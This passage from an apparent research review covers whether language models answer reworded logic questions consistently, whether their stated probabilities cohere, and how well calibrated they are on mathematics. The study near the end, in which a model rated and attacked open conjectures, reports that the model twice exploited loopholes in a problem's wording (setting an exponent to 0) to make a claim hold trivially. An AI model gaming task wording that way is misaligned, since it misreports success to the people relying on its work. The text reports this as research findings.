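| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 96.9 |

If GPT-5.4-mini had answered all five versions as reliably as the base question, with independent errors, it would have answered every version correctly in about 95% of the families (0.989^5). It did so in only 60.3%, so the rewordings themselves caused most of the failures. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 93%, but the actual result was 96.9%. Its few mistakes tended to fall in the same families.

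The passive voice made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini, so it can cope with some changes of wording. Its result on double negation is harder to interpret, because "Is it not the case that …?" has the ambiguity that Li and colleagues took care to avoid. The contrapositive is better evidence. In the example, the final question is word for word the same and only the rule changes, to a logically equivalent one. GPT-5.4-mini failed in 80 of the 290 families that had a contrapositive. (Some of these items are contrapositives only loosely. One asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be wrong.)

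### Whether "all" implies "some"

The GPT-5.4 models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. The results above use the default, which is no reasoning. Changing the setting to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4%, while just asking it to think step by step raised the score to 61.7%.

GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% only because large changes cancelled out. It gained 36 families across nested negation, propositional logic and conditional fallacies, and lost 36 on quantifier questions, which concern words such as "all" and "some". It rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, which includes questions such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, and fell from 92% to 20% on quantifier questions.

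All of GPT-5.4's errors on the quantifier questions were answers of "Cannot be determined". It gave this answer to 119 of the 250 questions at high effort, compared with 5 without reasoning, and every one was wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution.

Another explanation is that GPT-5.4 was following modern logic. Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, takes "All unicorns are hairy" to imply that there are unicorns, so some unicorns must be hairy. In modern logic, the sentence means only that anything that is a unicorn is hairy. This is true even if there are no unicorns, so someone who knows only that all unicorns are hairy cannot determine whether some are. *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* (2024) notes that 9 of the 24 traditionally valid forms of syllogism depend on the traditional assumption, called existential import, and that nearly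 all earlier datasets relied on it implicitly.

Zang and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible. When a prompt asked GPT-5 to consider whether the terms were empty, it accepted the 15 forms that are valid in both kinds of logic and rejected the other nine every time. Reasoning also moved other models towards modern logic. On English syllogisms about things that exist, Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic 70% of the time without reasoning, and its reasoning version agreed 98% of the time. A model that accepted every argument would agree 62.5% of the time.

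Gu and Chen give no example of a quantifier family, so readers can't check the explanation against the questions. But they describe the abstentions as a failure to accept "valid universal/existential inferences", which suggests that the questions involve inferring "some" from "all". However, o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and it got 90% on the quantifier rewordings, where a model that strictly followed modern logic would have abstained. Adding "at least one such thing exists" to each question would test the explanation, because the abstentions should disappear if it is correct.

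Even if the abstentions are correct, GPT-5.4 was inconsistent. It abstained on 38 of the 50 double negations and 24 of the 50 base questions. Subtracting the figures for the other versions from the total leaves 5 abstentions for the 50 contrapositives. GPT-5.4 therefore declined to answer the double negation but gave a definite answer to the contrapositive in at least 33 families. The two should be equivalent, in which case "Cannot be determined" is either right for both or wrong for both.

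### Rewording the steps of longer arguments

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, reworded the rules in multi-step deductions without changing the facts or the final question. For example, "if Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" can become "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club". When the rewordings mixed several kinds of change, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next changed between 21% and 38% of their verdicts, about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the original questions again. Explaining the equivalence rules in the prompt barely helped. Gemini's accuracy on the reworded problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell slightly.

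To test whether the reworded problems were just harder, Liu and colleagues compared two reworded versions with each other. Qwen3-Next gave different verdicts in 19.2% of cases, against 2.6% when it answered the same version twice. For o3, 12.5% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right, so neither version was much harder than the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise logical equivalence. This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because a model saw only one version at a time. It might make unrelated mistakes on two awkwardly worded versions and still recognise them as equivalent if it saw them side by side.

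Models that check formal proofs have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that they repeatedly judge the same kind of step inconsistently. All of the models sometimes confused negation with complementation. Two formulas are complements if either is the negation of the other, so "Q" and "not Q" are complements in either order, even though "Q" is not the negation of "not Q". The rule that derives "not P" from "if P, then not Q" and "Q" requires only that "not Q" and "Q" be complements.

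Some reported gaps between accuracy and consistency reflect ordinary mistakes more than contradictions. In *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, GPT-4.1 did best of 18 models, answering 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but its answers were consistent on only 46.7% of question sets. The sets contain just under four questions on average. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, independent errors at this rate would leave about 49% of sets consistent.

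### Inferences with "must" and "probably"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested inferences about certainty. For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that he is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. Their benchmark has 14,320 questions covering ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. Some questions are affirmative, such as "Is it true that …?", and others are negated, such as "Is it false that …?", with the correct answer reversed in the answer key. The 29 models answered with written reasoning turned off or minimized wherever the software allowed it.

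Average accuracy can be misleading when a model favors "Yes". Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.8% while answering "Yes" to almost everything. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "Yes" and those whose right answer is "No", and call the lower figure the model's "competence floor". A model that always answers "Yes" gets 0, and one that guesses at random gets about 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

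These figures probably understate what the best models can do, because some answers in the benchmark's key are questionable. For example, a question might say only that Savir might be at the party, then ask whether it is false that he will probably be there. The benchmark's answer is "Yes", but the premise doesn't settle how likely he is to be there, so a careful reader could answer "No" whether asked if the conclusion is false or if it is true. Gemma 4 31B answered 98% of the affirmative questions about invalid inferences correctly, but only 37% of the negated ones. Questions that ask whether drawing the conclusion is "valid" or "invalid" avoid this problem, and Gemma's accuracy on them rounds to 100%.

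The word "not" also caused errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" but 17.5% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". A score that far below 50% means the model systematically misread the questions. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that …?" can be a rhetorical question that expects agreement. If Sonnet read every such question as "Isn't it correct that …?", 82.5% of its answers were right.

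Weaker models do worse for reasons unrelated to negation. On affirmative questions alone, Gemma's floor rises to 0.977 and Opus's to 0.870, but still only 10 of the 29 models exceed 0.5. The other 19 mostly favour one answer regardless of the inference.

One of the invalid patterns goes from "A is probable" and "B is probable" to "A and B are both probable". If two independent events each have a probability of 0.6, the probability of both is only 0.36. Sonnet rejected this inference 96.5% of the time when it was about two people going to the same event, but only 56.5% of the time when it was about one person attending an event and giving a presentation. Qwen3-14B's rejection rate fell from 100% to 4%. Accepting the second inference is reasonable for anyone who uses what they know about presentations, because giving one normally means being there. The probability of both is then just the probability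 of the presentation, which is high by assumption. The lower rejection rates are therefore not clear evidence that the models fail to respect logical form.

### What right and wrong answers leave out

Most models in CRTBench ran at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable next token, so a "Yes" could have had a probability of 0.51 or 0.999. Suppose a model answers at once and its probability for "Yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 when someone replaces a rule with its contrapositive. The answer changes, but a bettor could gain only 0.02 from the difference. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same, but the bettor could gain 0.39. The probabilities behind a family of five correct answers can therefore be less coherent than those behind a family that contains a contradiction. Researchers also need the probabilities to test negation complementarity,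 that is, whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

Repeating a question gives a finer measure of a model's certainty than a single answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) collected 30 answers to each question on its own and 30 with an irrelevant sentence in front, such as one about tourists at an ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They gave a higher stability score when the distribution of answers changed less. They evaluated this score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. On arithmetic word problems, the average AUROC over 16 models was 0.917, compared with 0.532 for the confidence that the models stated. On high-school statistics, the stability score's AUROC was only 0.597.

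Stable answers are more often right, at least in simple arithmetic. But stability doesn't mean a model's confidence is justified, because a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it in every context.

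## Experiments on whether stated probabilities fit together

Most tests of whether language models follow the laws of probability use everyday matters, such as tomorrow's weather or the price of a stock. These tests are still relevant to logic, because a model that gives 0.3 to rain and 0.5 to no rain has in effect given the tautology "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. Researchers can spot this error without knowing whether it will rain, so they can also test models on questions that nobody can answer yet.

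### Early results

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, and of combinations of the two. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero, for example:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

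P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' errors depended on the balance of plus and minus terms. Sums like the first, with two of each, averaged near zero, while sums like the second, with one extra plus term, came out too high. People make the same errors. Zhu and Griffiths favour the explanation that prior expectations pull every answer towards 0.5. Suppose a model reports 0.8 times a coherent probability, plus 0.1. The added 0.1s cancel in the first sum, but one remains in the second. Such a model would still satisfy negation complementarity, because the pull raises one probability in the pair by as much as it lowers the other.

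Larger models made smaller errors, but no model gave coherent probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2025) tested negation directly in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, using claims whose truth is uncertain. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.10 in 59 of 100 pairs. Asking the model to think step by step reduced that number only to 56.

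### A statement and its negation

Li and colleagues ran the most careful test of negation. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 items has exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 items, the label states whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it states whether passages from a medical paper support answering the paper's question with yes, with no or with neither. For each label, they asked both whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. In the table, "yes" means a probability above 0.5 and "no" means one below 0.5.

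| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sum and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's first-token readout did worst on the label "entailment". It averaged 0.11 for the statement that the label applied and 0.42 for the statement that it did not, a total of only 0.53.

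The verbalised readout had fewer gaps above 0.1 than Jev but a larger average gap. About 70% of the numbers Qwen wrote were 0.95 or 0.05. The sum for a pair is exactly 1 if it writes one of each, and 1.90 if it writes 0.95 twice.

Li and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference between Jev and Qwen's first-token readout:

- **Noise.** Jev's answers vary slightly when someone repeats a question. From a second round of every question, Li and colleagues estimated that this variation alone would produce an average gap of 0.013, about a fifth of the actual one.
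- **Confidence.** A model that puts most statements near 0 or 1 may look more coherent simply because it has less room to waver. Li and colleagues therefore picked out the 253 pairs where the two systems gave the plain statement probabilities within 0.10 of each other. Jev's average gap there was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so the difference was as large as before.
- **Double negatives.** "The label is not contradiction" is awkward to read. Without the two labels that denote falsity, though, Qwen's gap rose to 0.385.
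- **Other answers.** Keeling and Street objected that the first-token formula ignores replies such as "probably". Here "yes" and "no" typically held about 97% of the probability, and dropping the cases where they held less than 80% changed almost nothing.

Jev is not coherent either. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. A pull towards 0.5 of the kind that Zhu and Griffiths describe would explain part of this. A pull strong enough to produce that sum would make Jev's average for "the label is X" 0.047 too high and its average for the opposite 0.047 too low. Jev's average for the opposite was 0.043 too low when the question worded it as "either Y or Z", but 0.007 too high when the question worded it as "not X". Jev's answers to these two equivalent wordings differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the negation gap itself,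 so part of that gap may be a general sensitivity to wording.

Jev's average gap was much smaller when it was confident. The gap was 0.142 where its probability for the plain statement lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 where that probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Qwen's first-token gap was almost the same in both groups, at 0.296 and 0.272. High confidence therefore did little to reduce Qwen's gap, which matters for simple necessary truths because a model should be confident about them.

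### Two readouts of one model

Exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is not X", whichever labels are correct. Qwen's two readouts missed these averages in opposite directions.

| Question | Coherent average | First-token | Verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that the label is X? | 0.333 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
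| Is it true that the label is not X? | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.713 |

If both readouts measured one underlying credence with only random error, they would agree on average. They differ by more than 0.2 on the second question, so at least one of them is biased. The 196 double rejections are therefore weak evidence that Qwen has low credence in both a statement and its negation. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout. The verbalised numbers are closer to coherent, but this doesn't show that they are the model's real credences, since a habit of writing 0.95 and 0.05 would have much the same effect.

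A general preference for the word "no" may bias the first token. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) asked eight models, including Qwen3.8-27B, to judge the actions in short moral stories in six languages. On plain yes/no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language. The average lean implies that the shares of "yes" answers to "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" add up to about 0.78, close to Qwen's average sum of 0.736. The comparison is loose because "no" can be a fair answer to both questions when an act is morally neutral. A uniform lean would also not explain why Qwen's first-token readout fell furthest short on the statements about what the label was not.

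Huang and colleagues also compared the opening "yes" or "no" with the rest of the sentence. The two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions but in 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". The first token can therefore contradict what the model writes next, and Li and colleagues had good reason to avoid negative questions. Probabilities that researchers extract from a model's internal activations can be incoherent too. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.206% of the pairs tested satisfied all four required inequalities.

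### The largest sure profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the best possible Dutch book against a whole set of answers instead of checking one law of probability at a time. They showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return, measured in units of the stock's usual daily variation. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session.

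One set of answers assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. If shares are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can gain 0.0111 by buying a third of a share in each of the two narrow ranges and selling a third of a share in the wide one. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the purchases pays what the bettor owes on the sale, and otherwise none of the shares pays.

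Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the most profitable bets of this kind. The unknowns are the 14 stakes and the guaranteed profit. For each of the four ranges, one constraint requires the bets together to gain at least the guaranteed profit if the return falls in that range. Another constraint limits the stakes to a total of 1. The maximum is what Dragonevskiy calls exploitability, so a profit of 0.002 also means that changing each answer by at most 0.002 would make the whole set coherent.

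Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

Halving the gap for each pair puts Li and colleagues' results on the same scale. They are then 0.147 for Qwen's first-token readout, 0.061 for its verbalised readout and 0.032 for Jev. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore far more coherent over 14 events than Jev was over two.

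The task may have been easier, though, because a model could be perfectly coherent by answering every question with the share of the past 60 days on which the event occurred. Adding the counts for each range to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent. But telling it to start from such counts and then apply its judgment made it less coherent, perhaps because it adjusted each event separately.

Irrelevant remarks reduced coherence more, in the worst cases raising the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. The two largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The effect of the second note is easy to explain, because the same 70% appeared in the question about an event and in the question about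 its opposite. If it pulled probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 a quarter of the way towards itself, they would become 0.4 and 0.7, which sum to 1.1 instead of 1.

Averaging five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only a little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. So the model could produce coherent numbers, but it did not do so reliably when asked each question separately.

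### Events and their descriptions

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models give equivalent statements the same probability, using pairs of forecasting questions that describe one event in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% probability to direct conflict between India and Pakistan causing at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but 10% to the death toll reaching four figures. Gemma 4 31B gave 20% and 10% respectively, so a more alarming second wording would not explain both results.

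Filbry and colleagues wrote ten sets of questions for each of three laws of probability, covering equivalent descriptions, negations and consequences. Gemini broke the third law when it gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% probability that it would close below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. When each question had its own chat, the models broke the law in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and law. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini broke a law in three of the 30 sets and Gemma in one. An older model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also improved markedly.

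The rates for separate chats overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, as a violation. They also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model might have given different answers to identical questions. Some paired descriptions are also not quite equivalent. In one pair, courts "block" postal-voting restrictions in one description and "strike down" the restrictions in the other, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

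The low rates within one chat don't prove that the models have stable credences either. A model that has its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract it from 100% to give a consistent answer. Filbry and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the models can apply the basic rules but don't keep a common set of probabilities from one chat to another. The probability a model gives in response to a single question in a new chat depends partly on the question's wording.

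### Probabilities that depend on a hidden fact

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on the law of total probability. If X is a claim and Z is some other fact that is either true or false, the law is

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) + P(not Z) × P(X | not Z).

In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from that source's record of past reports. One source is a newspaper, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these numbers in a separate session and compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the one its other answers implied.

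The table gives the average gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), over 90 items. This scale magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Around 0.5, a gap of 0.10 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
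| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The models' errors were very small on simpler checks. When probabilities had to add up to 1, every model's median error was 0.02 or less.

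Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Many of Gemini's gaps stayed on the same side of zero, so asking again would not remove them. Filbry and colleagues counted violations without making this distinction.

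Within every model, answers with large gaps were also, on average, two to five times as far from the truth as answers with small gaps. This is partly automatic, since two numbers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Users can still use the gaps to find unreliable answers without knowing the right ones.

Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but they come from different developers than most of the others and may differ from them in many other ways. Within each model, which is the better comparison, the gap was on average neither larger nor smaller when one wording of a question led to longer reasoning than another.

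But all seven models reasoned before answering, so the result does not show that reasoning is useless. Filbry and colleagues tested models with and without reasoning on problems about fictional proteins, with every number needed for the answer in the prompt. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the exact answer with it. Some reasoning can evidently help a lot, even if additional reasoning doesn't help further.

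### Why the results differ

Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models were more coherent. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found cases where larger models were less consistent. They tested base models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "A Golden Retriever is a …". If "dog" is an acceptable continuation, then "mammal" should be too. They adjusted the token probabilities to estimate how acceptable each word was, and counted a model as consistent if the pair respected the implication better than chance. The smallest Gemma 3 model was consistent in 80% of cases and the largest in 45%. Consistency also fell with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

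Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the way they read out probabilities supports this warning. "Dog" and "mammal" are alternatives for the next word, and people usually write "dog". A model that predicts text better should therefore give "dog" a larger lead in probability, even though every dog is a mammal. The adjustment multiplies the odds of both words by the same factor, so it cannot change which is more probable. Zhu and Griffiths asked chat models to state probabilities for complete statements, which are not alternatives for the same next word. The two findings are compatible, and neither establishes a general rule about model size.

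The results on negation seem to conflict more directly. GPT-4o and Qwen's first-token readout gave a statement and its negation probabilities that missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.10 in most pairs, while Potash's seven models had median misses of at most 0.02. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied negation complementarity almost perfectly. Some of the difference comes from the choice of statistic. Qwen's verbalised readout was within 0.1 in 88% of pairs, so its median miss was also small, but a few very large misses raised its average. Potash's models also reasoned first and worked from records in the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues turned Qwen's reasoning off and asked for judgments about the meaning of a text.

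Changing only the model, the readout or the task makes a large difference to how well the probabilities fit together. On the same stock questions, someone betting against Andrews and Sarkar's least coherent model could make about a hundred times as much guaranteed profit as against the most coherent. On the same labels, switching from first-token to verbalised probabilities cut Qwen's average gap by more than half and reversed its direction. In Potash's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average gap of zero on fault-diagnosis problems that gave all the numbers, and 0.64 on claims with several parts and evidence described only in words. None of these experiments varied all three factors together, so they cannot show which matters most.

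None of these experiments used mathematical statements either. The closest are Potash's items that state every probability, because the answer can then be calculated from the prompt and any remaining doubt is logical uncertainty. On the simpler of these items, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On claims with several parts, which need a longer calculation, GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.01, but Claude Haiku 5.5's was 0.38.

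## Confidence on hard mathematics and open conjectures

Experimenters can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing any right answers. Calibration is harder to measure because it requires knowing how often the model was right. Test problems come with answer keys, and Lean can check proofs of statements that were open until recently. Researchers have used both to study models' confidence in mathematics, but they have not all measured the same thing.

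### Truth, correctness and success

Suppose a mathematician has drafted a proof of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They might assign a probability of 0.98 to the conjecture being true, 0.10 to the draft being correct, and 0.12 to settling the question within a year.

Credence in a conjecture, credence that a draft proof of it is correct, and credence that the question will be settled constrain each other only loosely. A correct proof implies the conjecture, so credence in the draft can't exceed credence in the conjecture. Refuting a statement also settles it, so a person can give the statement 0.5 and still be almost sure of settling it, as someone about to run a primality test on a large number might.

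If a model answers "true" to a yes/no question, its answer is right exactly when the statement is true, so its confidence in the answer should equal its confidence in the statement. But a model's confidence can depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same multiple-choice answers when they appeared to come from the model and when they appeared to come from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was as high as 60% when the model appeared to have given them, but close to 0 when the user did.

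### Answers to set problems

Most work on calibration in mathematics concerns whether the model's own answer is correct. Two methods introduced in 2022 are still in use. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained models to state their confidence, which they called "verbalized probability". They argued that the token probabilities of a model like GPT-3 reflect uncertainty about how to word a claim, and that users need to know how uncertain the claim itself is. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed a method called p(True), in which they showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of "True" as the first token of the reply.

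*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared p(True) with several other confidence scores, some needing less computation and some more. The study tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on more than 2,000 word problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. The models reasoned in writing and then gave a numerical answer. To measure calibration, Ma and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The table gives this calibration error for two of the models.

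| Model and problems | Accuracy | Answer tokens | All tokens | p(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The "answer tokens" score is the average probability of the tokens in the final number. Qwen3-8B gave its final numbers a probability of almost exactly 1, whether they were right or wrong, because it was only copying the result of its written reasoning. With an accuracy of 0.810, the score's calibration error was therefore 0.190, the share of wrong answers.

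Averaging over all tokens, including the reasoning, reduced the error for every model and problem set. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that add up over a response, so that the average token probability tends to rise if the final answer will be right and fall if it will be wrong. But part of the success looks like luck, because Llama's average score seems to have stayed near 0.8 on both GSM8K and GSMHard, and it was well calibrated on GSM8K, where Llama happened to get about 80% right. The average on GSM8K must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, it was 0.350 + 0.457, or about 0.81, if Llama was overconfident in every band.

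The dropout score measures how much the probabilities of the final number change when random parts of the network are switched off over several runs. It did best on GSMHard, but it needs about five extra runs, and Ma and colleagues had to separately choose what share of the network to switch off for each model and problem set.

Ma and colleagues also tried a simple correction. Using problems with known answers, they fitted a rising curve that converts each score into the accuracy observed at that score. This cut the error of Llama's answer-token score on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 problems were enough for a large improvement. But when they fitted the curve on GSMHard and used it on GSM8K, the error rose by 0.189, because a curve fitted to problems the model usually fails makes it underconfident on problems it can solve.

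Larger models have little trouble with problems at this level. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and one human, and nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the mathematics questions. The human got 88% of those questions right.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove 398 research-level results in theoretical computer science and to give their confidence in each proof. An external verifier accepted 18.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs at the highest effort setting, and the model's calibration error was 10.8 percentage points. The verifier accepted only about 2% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, but that model's calibration error was also only about 2 points. *TCSAlgBench* notes that a model could achieve such a low error by giving low confidence to every proof, even if it couldn't identify the few good ones.

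### One hundred conjectures that a model chose

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, measured a model's confidence that it could settle open conjectures. On August 12, 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked for half to be obscure and half moderately well known, and for only those that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model also gave each conjecture a probability of success. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to the literature and computing tools.

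A proof and a counterexample both counted as success, so a high probability of success doesn't measure the model's confidence that a conjecture was true. One success, for example, was a family of curved spaces that refuted a conjectured bound.

Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 problems before calculating the results. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities, two of them by the model itself while it was preparing the list. Three did not make a clear true-or-false claim. In the last two, the model had exploited a gap in the wording. For one of these, it set an adjustable exponent to 0, which made the equation hold automatically.

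That left 87 conjectures. The model's average probability of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score summarises such a record in one number. For N forecasts it is

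(1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the stated probability and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always says 0.5 misses by 0.5 every time, whatever happens, and so scores 0.5² = 0.25. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.351, so it would have done better by saying 0.5 throughout.

Nearly all of that penalty came from how high its forecasts were on average. A constant forecast of 0.617 would have received almost the same penalty, 0.356, while a constant forecast of 0.103 would have received 0.093.

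The model did somewhat better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714 for telling solved conjectures from unsolved ones. It solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are useful for deciding what to work on first.

The evidence for this is thin. The nine solutions came from about six separate ideas, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also did not record how much effort went into each problem. If the copies of the model spent more effort on the conjectures with high ratings, the ratings may have helped cause the successes they predicted.

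The overconfidence is much better established, even though the model chose the problems. A calibrated forecaster solves about 60% of the problems it rates at 0.60, whichever ones it picks. But the study does not test ratings below 0.50, since the model kept no such problems. On a random list, the model might rate most conjectures near 0 and be right. The request for exactly 100 problems may also have pushed the ratings up. Nearly half of the 87 ratings fell between 0.50 and 0.59, as expected if the model rounded up weak candidates to fill the list.

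The model often mistook a promising reduction for a solution. It gave a conjecture about a minimal surface a confidence of 0.90, but its work ended with a set of inequalities that it could not prove. It gave another conjecture 0.85, but only reduced it to the signs of two explicit quantities, which it did not determine. Khaitan and colleagues remark that human mathematicians are not well calibrated about their chances of success either, though they did not test any humans.

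Lean checked all nine solutions. Some of the Lean proofs assume facts from geometry because Mathlib does not yet contain the theory needed to prove them.

### Conjectures drawn at random

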